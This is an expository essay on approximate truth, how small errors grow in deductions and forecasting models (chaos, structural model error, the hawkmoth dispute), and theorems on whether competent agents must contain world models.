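So inaccuracies, like uncertainties, add up along a chain in the worst case. The total error may be smaller, because some copies may be too long and others too short. The steps between premises and conclusion can also change the size of an error. Adding a metre to two lengths leaves the difference between them unchanged, but squaring them roughly doubles a small percentage difference. Mathematicians can require that an operation never increases distances, and *Compact Quantitative Theories of Convex Algebras* (2025) shows how to write this requirement as a set of such approximate equations.

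Some deductions turn a tiny inaccuracy into a completely false conclusion. Suppose a bridge has a limit of 10 tonnes and a lorry weighs 10.01, but the weighbridge shows 9.99. The driver validly deduces that the lorry is within the limit, and he is wrong, although the reading was only 0.2 per cent too low. The philosopher Thomas Weston, who studied approximate truth in the 1980s, asked which inferences are continuous, meaning that we can make the conclusion as accurate as we like by making the premises accurate enough. Duhem had made a similar demand of any deduction that physicists use. Weston found that many common inferences are not continuous. Scientific realists usually claim only that our theories are approximately true, so he warned them not to apply deductive logic to those theories indiscriminately.

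Some logicians had hoped to calculate the inaccuracy of a complex statement from that of its parts using Łukasiewicz logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1. Weston argued in *Approximate truth and Łukasiewicz logic* (1988) that its rules are unsuitable, and that perhaps no rule of this kind would work. If two rods are each exactly 100 centimetres long, "The first rod is 99 centimetres long and the second is 101" is close to the truth, but "The first rod is 99 centimetres long and the first rod is 101" is impossible, even though its two parts are just as close to the truth.

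Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1989), in *On Approximate Truth*, count a sentence as approximately true of a situation if it is exactly true of another situation that approximates the first. On this definition, anything that follows from a single approximately true sentence is also approximately true, because it is true of the same neighbouring situation. A conclusion that follows from two approximately true premises can fail to be approximately true. "The rod is 99 centimetres long" and "the rod is 101 centimetres long" may both be approximately true, but no situation makes them true together.

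This helps to explain why scientists reason from idealizations, which in Norton's sense are systems other than the one being studied, and not just from lists of inexact statements. All the premises of the textbook pendulum calculation are true of one imaginary pendulum, so the conclusion is true of it as well. The physicist then only has to ask whether the imaginary pendulum is close enough to the real one. The two must be close in the quantity that the conclusion describes, however, and a cylinder is not close to Norton's very long ellipsoid in this way.

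*A Logic for Approximate Reasoning* (Ying, 1994) keeps truth exact but lets a rule apply when a fact only approximately matches its condition. Given the rule "if a tomato is red, it is ripe" and the fact that a tomato is crimson, a reasoner can conclude that it is ripe, to a degree that depends on how similar red and crimson are. In Ying's system, the degree of a whole chain is that of its worst match, so a long chain can have as high a degree as a short one. However, Ying assumes that if a resembles b and b resembles c to at least some degree, then a resembles c to at least that degree. The carpenter's shelves break this assumption, because each is very similar to the next but the last is very different from the first.

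### Consequences that nobody has worked out

So far we have assumed the agent sees that its premises entail the conclusion. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne stated that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so it isn't prime. Mersenne accepted the rules of arithmetic but didn't see that they entail this. By the uncertainty bound, his confidence that the number was prime should have been no greater than his doubt about those rules.

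Edgington accepts that Mersenne's beliefs were in one sense inconsistent, but thinks a standard of rationality that only a logically omniscient being could meet is of little use to people. She sets the problem aside and relies only on logical connections that people can easily recognize. People can make mistakes even with these. She once asked her students for the probabilities of snow, hail, and various combinations of them in the same fortnight, and some of their answers were inconsistent.

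Better methods can't completely remove this limit. Checking whether 300 yes-or-no statements can all be true by trying every combination of 300 unknown facts would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are faster methods for many problems of this kind, but nobody has found one that is fast for all of them. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from its premises in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". A computer can still list every valid argument in that logic, but Osherson and his colleagues proved that no computer can list all the theorems of their logic of approximate truth.

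Adams and Levine add that a person who can't see the connection isn't justified in believing a conclusion just because the premises entail it. They leave open how people can check, while reasoning, that they aren't moving from probable premises to an improbable conclusion. People also make slips. Hume remarked that merchants arrange long accounts so that errors show up, rather than trusting their arithmetic alone. We can treat "I have made no slip" as one more premise. If a calculation has 100 steps, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake, this premise could be up to 10 per cent uncertain.

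### Are there any exact conclusions?

*Models of Science* (1988) argues that the picture of scientists as deducing consequences from theories is an idealization, like frictionless motion in mechanics. Someone might go further and claim that every deduction an agent makes is an approximation.

This is false as a claim about the steps of reasoning, because only some of them are inexact. Replacing sin θ with θ is one example. *Effective Validity* (Moir, 2019) proposes a more general notion of validity for such steps, which give approximately correct results under restricted conditions and become unreliable outside them. But John's step from "Dullard or Bright" and "not Bright" to "Dullard" is exact, even if his premises are doubtful.

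Every conclusion about the world may be inexact. The philosopher Paul Teller defends a strong version of this claim in *Modeling Truth* (2016), where he argues that almost nothing we say is literally true. He argued in an earlier paper, *Language and the complexity of the world* (2014), that the world is too complicated for our words to attach to precisely defined things and properties. On his view, every statement is therefore inaccurate, imprecise (roughly, vague) or both, with the possible exception of finite mathematics, such as simple arithmetic. Teller doesn't object to calling statements true, and he thinks exact truth is a very useful idealization.

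Theorems about a model are one apparent exception. In the textbook pendulum, wide and narrow swings take exactly the same time. Teller has doubts even about rich mathematical theories, because Putnam's argument showed that they allow unintended interpretations, but we can set those doubts aside because the theorem is about the model. Applying it to a real pendulum requires the further premise that the real pendulum is like the model in this respect, and that premise is not exactly true.

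Counting gives a better exception. If there are thirteen people in a room, at least two of them were born in the same calendar month. This conclusion is about the world, and it is exact. Teller would ask what counts as a person in the room, just as he asks how big an object must be for "the Earth has exactly one moon" to be true. The answer matters if someone is standing in the doorway, but if everybody is sitting round a table, every reasonable answer gives thirteen. The person who counted may have made a mistake, which makes the conclusion uncertain but not approximate.

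The hardest case Teller raises against his own view is the statement that a man who measures about six feet is between three and nine feet tall. He replies that the man has no single exact height, since people's heights vary by about half an inch a day and also depend on posture and hair. But however we settle those questions, his height is well within that range. This argument resembles a general theory on which a vague statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise. Teller objects to that theory because "admissible" is also vague. His objection matters when some borderline interpretation would make the statement false, but here none comes close. So even if "height" has no exact meaning, the statement seems to be true in the ordinary sense that Teller wants to keep, and calling it an approximation adds nothing.

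An agent can often get an exact conclusion by starting from a weaker premise. The lorry driver can't safely conclude that his load is legal from a reading of 9.99 tonnes, but he can from a reading of 7 tonnes if the weighbridge is never wrong by more than 1 per cent. A farmer who concludes from Volterra's model that spraying will leave her with more prey doesn't need to know how many insects there are or how fast they breed, but she does need to know that the spray kills the predators too.

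## How fast do small errors in a model grow?

The lorry driver's deduction failed because a tiny error in his premise reversed the conclusion. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Duhem argued that physicists must guard against this. Proving only that one exactly true statement follows from another is "of no use to the physicist", he wrote (reprinted in Guillaume 2011, *On the Philosophical Import of Some Accomplishments of Newton da Costa*). The physicist must also prove that the conclusion stays approximately right when the premise is only approximately true, and must find out how the sizes of the two errors are related.

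Duhem's example came from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who had studied how a point moves freely over certain curved surfaces. Duhem compared such a surface to the forehead of a bull whose horns and ears stretch to infinity. Some paths circle the right horn for ever, and others eventually go off along a horn or an ear. The point's exact position and direction determine a single path, but a measurement gives only a small spot and a narrow bundle of directions. Hadamard showed that a bundle containing a path that circles for ever always contains others that leave, along any horn or ear we choose. With a better measurement, these "unfaithful companions" go round more times before they leave, but some always remain in the bundle, so a physicist cannot determine from any measurement whether the point will stay.

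Some deductions meet Duhem's demand. *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (Dethier 2021) compares two ways of finding the law of gravity. One uses the shape of a planet's orbit. If the planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at a focus, the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. If the Sun is at the centre of the ellipse instead, the pull grows in proportion to the distance. In a nearly circular orbit, such as that of Venus, the focus and the centre are very close together, so a slight mistake about the Sun's position would give a completely wrong law.

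Newton preferred to infer the law from the planet's nearest and farthest points from the Sun. If the pull varies as the distance to the power n, a planet in a nearly circular orbit turns through 180/√(n + 3) degrees between those points. An angle of 180 degrees gives n = −2, the inverse-square law, and an angle of 180.1 degrees gives n = −2.001, so a small error in the measured angle causes only a small error in the law.

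### One step at a time

Many models predict the next state of a system from its present state, and people forecast further ahead by applying the model again and again. Suppose the true rule is T and the model's rule is F. After t steps the true state is x, the model's prediction is m, and the distance between them is e(t). Suppose also that F and T never differ by more than ε when they start from the same state, and that F never moves two states more than L times as far apart as they were. Then

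e(t+1) = |F(m) − T(x)| ≤ |F(m) − F(x)| + |F(x) − T(x)| ≤ L·e(t) + ε.

The model stretches the old error by a factor of at most L and adds a new one of at most ε. If the starting state is exactly right, repeating this gives

e(t) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

Suppose ε is 0.005. A cup of tea that loses a tenth of its excess warmth every minute has L = 0.9. The sum in brackets can never exceed 10, so a model of the tea that is wrong by at most 0.005 degrees each minute is never wrong by more than 0.05 degrees. If L is 1, as for a clock that gains a little every hour, the errors add up to at most 0.5 after 100 steps. If L is 2, the limit on the error is 0.635 after seven steps and 1.275 after eight, which is no limit at all for a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1.

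Like the bound on the uncertainty of a deduced conclusion, this describes only the worst case.

A mistake about the starting state adds L^t·e(0) to the limit. When L is 2, the total becomes

e(t) ≤ 2^t (e(0) + ε) − ε.

In this formula, an error of ε in the model has the same effect as an error of ε in the starting state. The formula also shows when better measurement stops being worthwhile. If both errors are 0.005, removing the starting error altogether halves the limit, which extends the forecast by only one step.

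### Errors in the starting state

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in a number from an earlier printout, which gave 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, but after two simulated months they no longer resembled each other. The equations were identical, so the rounding alone had caused the difference. His 1963 paper, *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reproduced this behaviour, which mathematicians call sensitive dependence on initial conditions, with three equations for a fluid heated from below.

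In such a system, errors grow on average by a fixed factor in a fixed time, so better measurements always extend the forecast. If errors double every two days, each halving of the starting error adds two days. Lorenz later raised a different possibility, which Physics Today's *The Real Butterfly Effect* (2024) takes to be the meaning of the butterfly in his famous 1972 talk. Even if forecasters could observe a 1,000-kilometre storm system perfectly, errors at scales of a kilometre or less would eventually spoil the forecast of the whole system. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so each further refinement may add less time than the last. If the gains were four days, then two, then one, and so on, they would never total more than eight days.

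### Fish in a pond

Lorenz's two runs used the same equations. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley and colleagues asked what happens when the equations are slightly wrong. They call this structural model error. It differs from getting a number in the equations wrong, because when the form of the equations is wrong, no choice of numbers makes the model perfect.

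The demon comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every law and every detail of the present and could therefore calculate the whole future. Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices, who can both calculate without limit. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law but can measure the present only roughly. The Freshman has the same rough measurements and a law that is only nearly right.

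They have to forecast the density of fish in a pond, as a fraction r of the most it can hold, from one week to the next. The Freshman uses a well-known equation called the logistic map,

next week's density = 4r(1 − r).

The true law is a more complicated formula involving the fourth power of r. It simplifies to

next week's density = y − 0.02·y(1 − y), where y = 4r(1 − r).

Since y(1 − y) is at most 1/4, the two laws' predictions one week ahead from the same density differ by at most 0.005, and their graphs are hard to tell apart. Yet for a pond that starts at exactly 0.2, they give the following densities.

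| Week | Freshman's law | True law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

The logistic map can multiply a small error by as much as 4 when the pond is nearly empty or nearly full, but on average the factor is 2. This is because a density of sin²θ becomes 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), the next week, so the angle and any error in it double every week.

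The apprentices know that their measurements are rough, so they forecast probabilities. In the simulation, Frigg and colleagues picked a true starting density at random and scattered 1,024 points around it to represent the densities the measurement allowed. They moved every point forward under both laws and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal bins between 0 and 1. The two sets of counts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but barely overlapped after eight. By then, the Freshman gave a high probability to densities that didn't occur and almost none to the one that did.

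They repeated this with 2,048 random starting points, in case the first was unusual. They compared the week-eight forecasts using relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero for identical forecasts and could reach about 10.4 here. Only about a quarter of the Freshman's forecasts agreed with the Senior's. Almost half had a relative entropy of 7 or more, close to the 8.23 of the first case. Even the modest disagreement at week four was enough to bankrupt a casino that set its odds by the Freshman's probabilities.

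### What probabilities can repair

The Senior can't say what the pond's density will be in eight weeks, but her probabilities are right because each of her points changes exactly as a real pond starting at that density would. If 300 of the 1,024 points land in a bin, then about 29 per cent of the ponds that fit her measurement will be in that bin. As the weeks pass, her points spread out and her forecast becomes vaguer, but its probabilities are still right.

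The Freshman's points follow paths that no real pond would follow, even the point that starts at the true density. Adding more points doesn't help, because they all obey the wrong law. Frigg and colleagues conclude that we can cope with sensitive dependence by forecasting probabilities, but that nothing comparable works against structural error.

An obvious fix is to assign probabilities to many possible laws as well as many starting points. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can define the class of all possible models of a pond, that there is no standard way to assign probabilities over such a class, and that the models a person can actually try may not include the true one. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer (2018), in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, reply that Frigg and colleagues underrate the statistical tools for handling uncertainty about models, though they accept that the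 limits are serious in climate science.

A cruder repair would help a great deal, at least for the pond. Suppose the Freshman knows that his law is never wrong by more than 0.005 in a week, and adds a random error of up to that size to every point every week. The true pond's path is then among those his points might follow. He won't get the Senior's probabilities, because the real errors follow a rule and aren't random. But his points will spread out sooner, so his forecast will be vague instead of confidently wrong. He needs a reliable figure for his one-week error, which he can get by comparing last week's forecasts with what happened.

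After 16 and 32 weeks, the two apprentices' forecasts look alike again, because both have settled into the long-run pattern of the logistic map. A pond that follows this map spends about 11 per cent of its time in each of the lowest and highest of the 32 bins, but only about 2 per cent in each of the middle ones. Someone who cares only about long-run frequencies might therefore ignore the difference between the forecasts at week eight. Frigg and colleagues warn that similar laws don't always have similar long-run patterns, and that a changing system such as the Earth's climate may have no settled pattern.

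### The hawkmoth dispute

Erica Thompson, a colleague of Smith's, coined the term "hawkmoth effect" for the damage that small structural errors can do, after a less conspicuous relative of the butterfly. Thompson and Smith write in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that a modeller can be arbitrarily close to the correct equations and still not be close to the right answer.

One contrived pond is not enough evidence that this happens often. Frigg and colleagues based their general argument on the mathematical idea of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves its overall pattern of behaviour the same. Maurício Peixoto proved in 1962 that almost every system describing continuous motion on a surface is stable, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can make any unstable one stable. Stephen Smale proved in 1966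 that this fails in higher dimensions, where there are systems that no sufficiently small change can make stable. Frigg and colleagues concluded that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that it is stable, instead of leaving critics to show that it isn't. They admitted that they had plausible arguments, not a proof, that probability forecasts from an unstable system go wrong.

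Several philosophers connected with the University of South Florida disagreed. Goodwin and Winsberg, in *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), treated the case as an argument by analogy from the pond to other models, and looked for where the analogy fails. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accepted that model error sometimes seems to destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, and asked how common this is. According to Dethier, they objected that small mistakes in the equations of an unstable system can become large ones but won't necessarily, and that there is no general way to say how close one equation is to another. They concluded that each model must be examined individually.

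Knowing that a model is structurally unstable is little help in judging how fast its errors grow. A frictionless pendulum is structurally unstable, because the slightest drag makes its otherwise endless swinging die away. But if drag reduces the width of each swing by 0.01 per cent, the frictionless model is still within about 1 per cent of the true width after 100 swings.

Errors can also grow fast without any change in the overall pattern. A continuous relabelling of densities turns one pond law into the other, so the two behave alike in the sense that matters for structural stability. Each history under the true law has a partner under the Freshman's law that starts from a slightly different density. For the pond that starts at 0.2, the partner starts at about 0.19807 and stays within 0.002 of the true density in all eight weeks, so the Freshman's law can describe this pond very well.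 The error in his law has about the same effect as an error of 0.002 in the starting density, roughly in line with the formula for L = 2.

This also shows that the Freshman's forecasts are dangerous when he knows the present state of the pond much more accurately than he knows its law. Eight doublings multiply a gap by 256, so if his starting points had been spread over 0.002 on either side of 0.2, they would have covered most of the possible densities by week eight, including the true one. His forecast would have been nearly useless but not misleading. The two forecasts can be disjoint only if the starting points are very close together.

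The pond may be unusual in having such a path. Frigg and colleagues cite Kevin Judd and Smith, who argue that, in general, no path of an imperfect model stays consistent forever with observations of the real system.

Mayo-Wilson (2015), in *Structural Chaos*, proved a result that doesn't depend on structural stability. Suppose the true law is chaotic, and a scientist counts as possible every law that her finite and slightly imprecise data can't distinguish from it. Then laws as similar to the true one as we like lead from the same starting state to every region of possible states. The proof needs laws that make sudden jumps at isolated points, so it gives Frigg and colleagues less support than it seems to. Mayo-Wilson says the result amounts to an instance of Hume's problem of induction. It doesn't apply to a scientist who has reason to rule out sudden jumps, as most physicists think they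 have.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, noted that the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that structural error is a real worry in some cases, and they differ mainly about how many. He added that Smale's theorem leaves room for whole families of stable climate models. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, replied that Winsberg had dismissed their points in at least four publications and that the criticisms fail. They restated their claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics is structurally unstable, then structural error limits in principle how well the model can supply probabilities that people can act on. This is easier to defend than the suggestion that most forecasts are suspect, but the limit may be very far off.

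Dethier makes the same point about chaos. The solar system is chaotic, but a small error in a planet's position grows by a factor of only about 2.7 every five million years. Over a century this growth is not noticeable, and astronomers predict the planets' positions extremely well. Newton's equations are also slightly wrong about Mercury, but after 100 years the error is only about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width.

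### Weather forecasts

The atmosphere is harder to predict than the planets because errors grow within days. Estimates of the doubling time of small errors in large weather patterns range from about one day to two and a half days. If errors double every day and a half, they grow about a hundredfold in ten days. Weather models also have many structural errors. For example, they divide the air into boxes at least several kilometres wide and replace individual clouds with rules for their average effect.

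The success of weather forecasting is evidence that small structural errors in a model don't generally ruin probability forecasts. Since about 1980, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by roughly a day per decade, so a six-day forecast became about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, however good the model, because of errors in the starting state.

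Structural error still matters a great deal. In 1982 Lorenz found a way to estimate its share without knowing the true equations. He compared two forecasts for the same day, one made a day later than the other. Because both came from the same model, the growing difference between them showed how fast starting errors grow when the model itself isn't at fault. He then compared the forecasts with the actual weather, and the extra error gave an idea of how much of the error came from the model. In 2001 David Orrell, Smith and others concluded that model error was a major source of forecast error for the first three days. They also found that its contribution grew roughly as the square root of time, far more slowly than by repeated doubling, so it was only about 1.7 times as large after three days as after one.

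Forecasters deal with both kinds of error in much the way that would help the Freshman. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting states. Varying only the starting states gave overconfident forecasts, with the real weather falling outside the range of the runs too often. Since the late 1990s the centre has also made random changes to the model's equations during each run, which widens the range. New observations correct the starting state several times a day, so errors grow for at most a couple of weeks.

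Forecasters can check their probabilities by collecting the days to which they gave a 30 per cent chance of rain and counting how often it rained. If it rained on 45 per cent of those days, they can correct later forecasts. Frigg and colleagues say that outside their thought experiment we have no means of telling when a model's probabilities are misleading, but they add in a footnote that we may have such means for systems that keep returning to similar states. Weather returns to similar states often enough for this check to work, at least for common events.

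Their criticism is much stronger against some climate projections. Their main target was UKCP09, a British government project of 2009 that gave probabilities for the local climate as far ahead as the 2090s. It included details such as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080, and daily weather at a resolution of 5 kilometres. Nobody can check hundreds of such forecasts against what happened, and the climate of 2080 won't match any on record. Frigg and colleagues object to the precise local probabilities. They stress that their argument casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observation support. Dethier similarly reads their argument as a reason to doubt that modellers can make climate projections much more precise.

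## Does an agent need an internal model at all?

Weather forecasters can work with a faulty model because new observations correct it several times a day. An agent that could watch its surroundings all the time might not need a model at all.

The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik thought that agents need an internal model. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) began with the fact that thought can predict events, which lets engineers design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building one and waiting to see whether it collapses. He suggested that an animal might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out actions on the model and react to emergencies before they happened.

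Such a model doesn't have to look like the world. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Craik described Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds together oscillations of different frequencies. The total rises and falls as the sea does at a given place, though nothing in the machine looks like a tide. Craik died at 31, before he could develop the idea in detail (Williams, 2017).

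Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took the opposite view, that the world is its own best model. His paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each robot ran several simple systems side by side, each linking perception directly to action. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drinks cans in this way. When it detected a can, it drove up to it and stopped. The arm began to reach whenever the wheels had stopped, without receiving any signal about the can, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers.

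Brooks later complained that people criticized him for advocating no representation at all. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes him saying he was arguing against the assumption that a robot needs an objective model whose parts correspond one to one with things in the world.

Craik and Brooks had different tasks in mind. Herbert could find out whether a can was there by driving up to it, with little risk, but an engineer can't safely find out whether a bridge will hold by sending a lorry across. Since the 1970s, several researchers have tried to prove which tasks require a model.

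### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady, such as a heating system or an airport control tower. The outcome depends on what happens in the system and on what the regulator does. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

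H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot. A system that warms the house on cold days, cools it on hot days and does nothing on mild days might keep it at exactly 20 degrees, so the temperature has an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby considered any regulator that makes this entropy as low as possible. In each kind of weather, all the actions such a regulator takes must lead to the same temperature. If two of them led to different temperatures, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the one that led to the more common temperature. Choosing at random among actions that lead to the same temperature achieves nothing, so the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same weather, which makes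 its action a function of the weather.

The theorem proves only this. Conant and Ashby called a regulator of this kind a model of the system and concluded that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. They acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but called these unnecessarily complex.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people dispute whether it proves what its title says. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The proof assumes that the regulator already has the state of the system, so it doesn't have to infer anything. To count as a model,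 its output need only be a function of that state. A device that copied the state to its output would qualify, as would a heater that did the same thing every day, because a constant is also a function of the weather. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since the temperature of a house that is always at 40 degrees has zero entropy.

Wentworth's repair adds a gap between learning and acting. Suppose a woman watches ten tosses of a coin that may be biased, and can keep only a short note. Later a stranger offers her a bet on the next toss. If she knows the bet will be at even odds, she only needs to write "heads" or "tails". If the stranger might offer any odds, she needs to record the number of heads. Each of the eleven possible numbers implies a different probability of heads on the next toss, and there are always some odds at which the difference would change her decision. The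 order of the tosses doesn't affect any bet, so the shortest adequate note leaves it out.

Her note is then equivalent to her posterior for the coin's bias. Wentworth proves that this holds in general if the agent makes the best possible decisions, has to store information until it needs it, has reason to store as little as possible, and can later face enough different problems. If the woman had no reason to keep her note short, she could write down every toss and still bet perfectly, without summarizing them in a model. Herbert faced only one problem, so it doesn't meet the last condition.

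### The internal model principle

Control engineers proved a narrower result in the 1970s. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, showed that if a controller is to keep working perfectly when the system's properties change slightly, it needs feedback from the quantity it controls and an internal model of the pattern followed by the outside signals it has to track or resist. The result became known by the title of their 1976 paper, *The internal model principle of control theory*.

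Suppose a house is always h degrees warmer than the air outside, where h is the heating level, and the target is 20 degrees. One controller sets h to four times the shortfall. If it is 10 degrees outside, the house settles at 18, because a shortfall of 2 degrees gives a heating level of 8. It can't stay at 20, since the heating would then switch off. Another controller adds half the shortfall to h every minute. It stops adjusting h only when there is no shortfall, so it brings the house to exactly 20 degrees at any steady outside temperature. If the air outside cools by a degree every minute, the house stays 2 degrees too cold. To remove that shortfall, the controller must also store the rate at which to raise the heating.

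Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, uses only sets and functions to explain why a controller that regulates perfectly by error feedback needs an internal model. Such a controller gets information from outside only when there is an error, so while it regulates perfectly it gets none. A heating controller must still produce exactly the heat that the changing weather requires, so it has to generate the same pattern itself. A stored heating level is a model of steady weather, and a stored rate of change is a model of weather that changes steadily. Wonham compares this to the river pilot in Mark Twain's memoirs, who teaches his apprentice to steer by the shape of the river in his head rather than the one he sees.

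The internal model principle justifies the word "model" better than the good regulator theorem does, because the controller's own changes must copy the changes outside. But it applies only to perfect regulation. People who don't mind a house at 18 degrees can use the first controller, which contains no such model. The principle also requires a model only of the outside signal, not of the house, the street or the rest of the weather.

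Conant and Ashby called regulation by error inferior because it acts only after an error has occurred. A cow's brain regulates this way when it makes the body produce more heat after the blood cools. In a stream of icy air, however, nerves in the skin respond before the blood cools. When the weather departs from the pattern they can reproduce, the controllers in Wonham's theorem also remove errors only after they occur.

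### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A heating system has a single job, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know to be good at many jobs. In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in and chooses an action, and each possible next state then follows with some fixed probability P. A world model is a set of approximations to these probabilities.

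The agent receives goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal's depth is the number of steps that have to happen in order. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. An agent has a failure rate of δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of them is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. The theorem states that someone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate every P with an error of at most

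√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this bound is about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.0105 at a depth of 5,001. Greater depth can also compensate for a much less competent agent. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the agent may be only a tenth as successful as the best possible one, the error at a depth of 5,001 is at most 0.032.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two outcomes. Suppose a door sticks, and opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it. We let the robot choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times in its next ten pushes or that it opens more than r times. The robot has to commit to one with its first action, say by turning on a green light or a red one. When r is 0, "more than r" is almost certain to succeed, and when r is 10, "at most r" can't fail, so the robot must change its choice somewhere in between. The probability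 of at most six openings is 0.35 and that of at most seven is 0.62, so a perfect robot changes to "at most r" when r reaches 7. From this change we can conclude, without seeing the door, that it opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

A less capable robot may change its choice at the wrong point, but not far from the right one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the less likely goal only if that goal is at least half as likely as the other. In this example, it could change only at 6, 7 or 8. More pushes narrow this range, so the error shrinks as the depth grows.

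The choices of an agent that cares only about the next step reveal much less. If it wants the door open immediately, it has to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not how often pushing works. It will push whether pushing and pulling work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even one that pursues its goals perfectly, give no useful bounds on any transition probability.

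Agents with long-term goals can also be ignorant of rare events. Suppose pushing the door breaks its hinge one time in 1,000. With δ at 0.1 and a depth of 51, the bound on the error is 0.0067, nearly seven times that probability, so an agent that treated the hinge as unbreakable could still meet the standard. An event that happens once in 1,000 pushes will seldom spoil a task that takes 50. The bound doesn't fall below 0.001 until the depth is more than 2,200. Competence in the theorem depends only on how often the agent achieves its goals, not on how bad its failures are, so an agent can be very competent by this measure without having learned about a rare disaster.

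Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model. This doesn't refute Brooks's account of Herbert, because Herbert had one goal and could look before each move. The robot at the door can't look first, because it has to choose its light before its first push, and every push after that counts. If it could practise on the door beforehand, it could start out knowing nothing. The theorem therefore applies to agents that must do well on the first attempt. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent will have to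 learn as it goes where no good enough model can be learned in advance.

### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between "at most r" and "more than r" succeeds half the time however often the door opens, so its failure rate for these goals is at most 0.5 even if it knows nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. For a door that opens half the time, a δ of 0.1 and goals with 50 pushes, the error is then at most about 0.12.

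The theorem still holds when states are hidden, even if they all look the same and the agent never knows where it is, because the goals have no deadline. A robot that wanders and acts at random will sooner or later push the door ten times, and the door will open about as often as it would for any other robot. The robot needs knowledge only for its first action, when it picks the more likely outcome, and it may then achieve the goal without ever finding out.

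Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating goals in terms of the real states. If goals mention only what the agent can observe, and every state looks the same to it, then the agent can be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long. Since real agents have deadlines and limited senses, the theorem for hidden states seems to be more about this way of defining goals than about real agents.

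Cifuentes also shows that much simpler choices are enough. If a perfect robot would rather bet on three openings in a row than on one failure to open, then P³ is at least 1 − P, so P is at least 0.68. If it would rather bet on one failure than on four openings in a row, then P is at most about 0.72. With such two-way choices, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

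### In the agent or in our description of it?

Richens and colleagues prove only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A designer who knows the door's probability could work out which light is right for each value of r and give the robot a list of the answers. We could then recover the probability from the robot's choices, although the robot never predicts anything. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) observes that people use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

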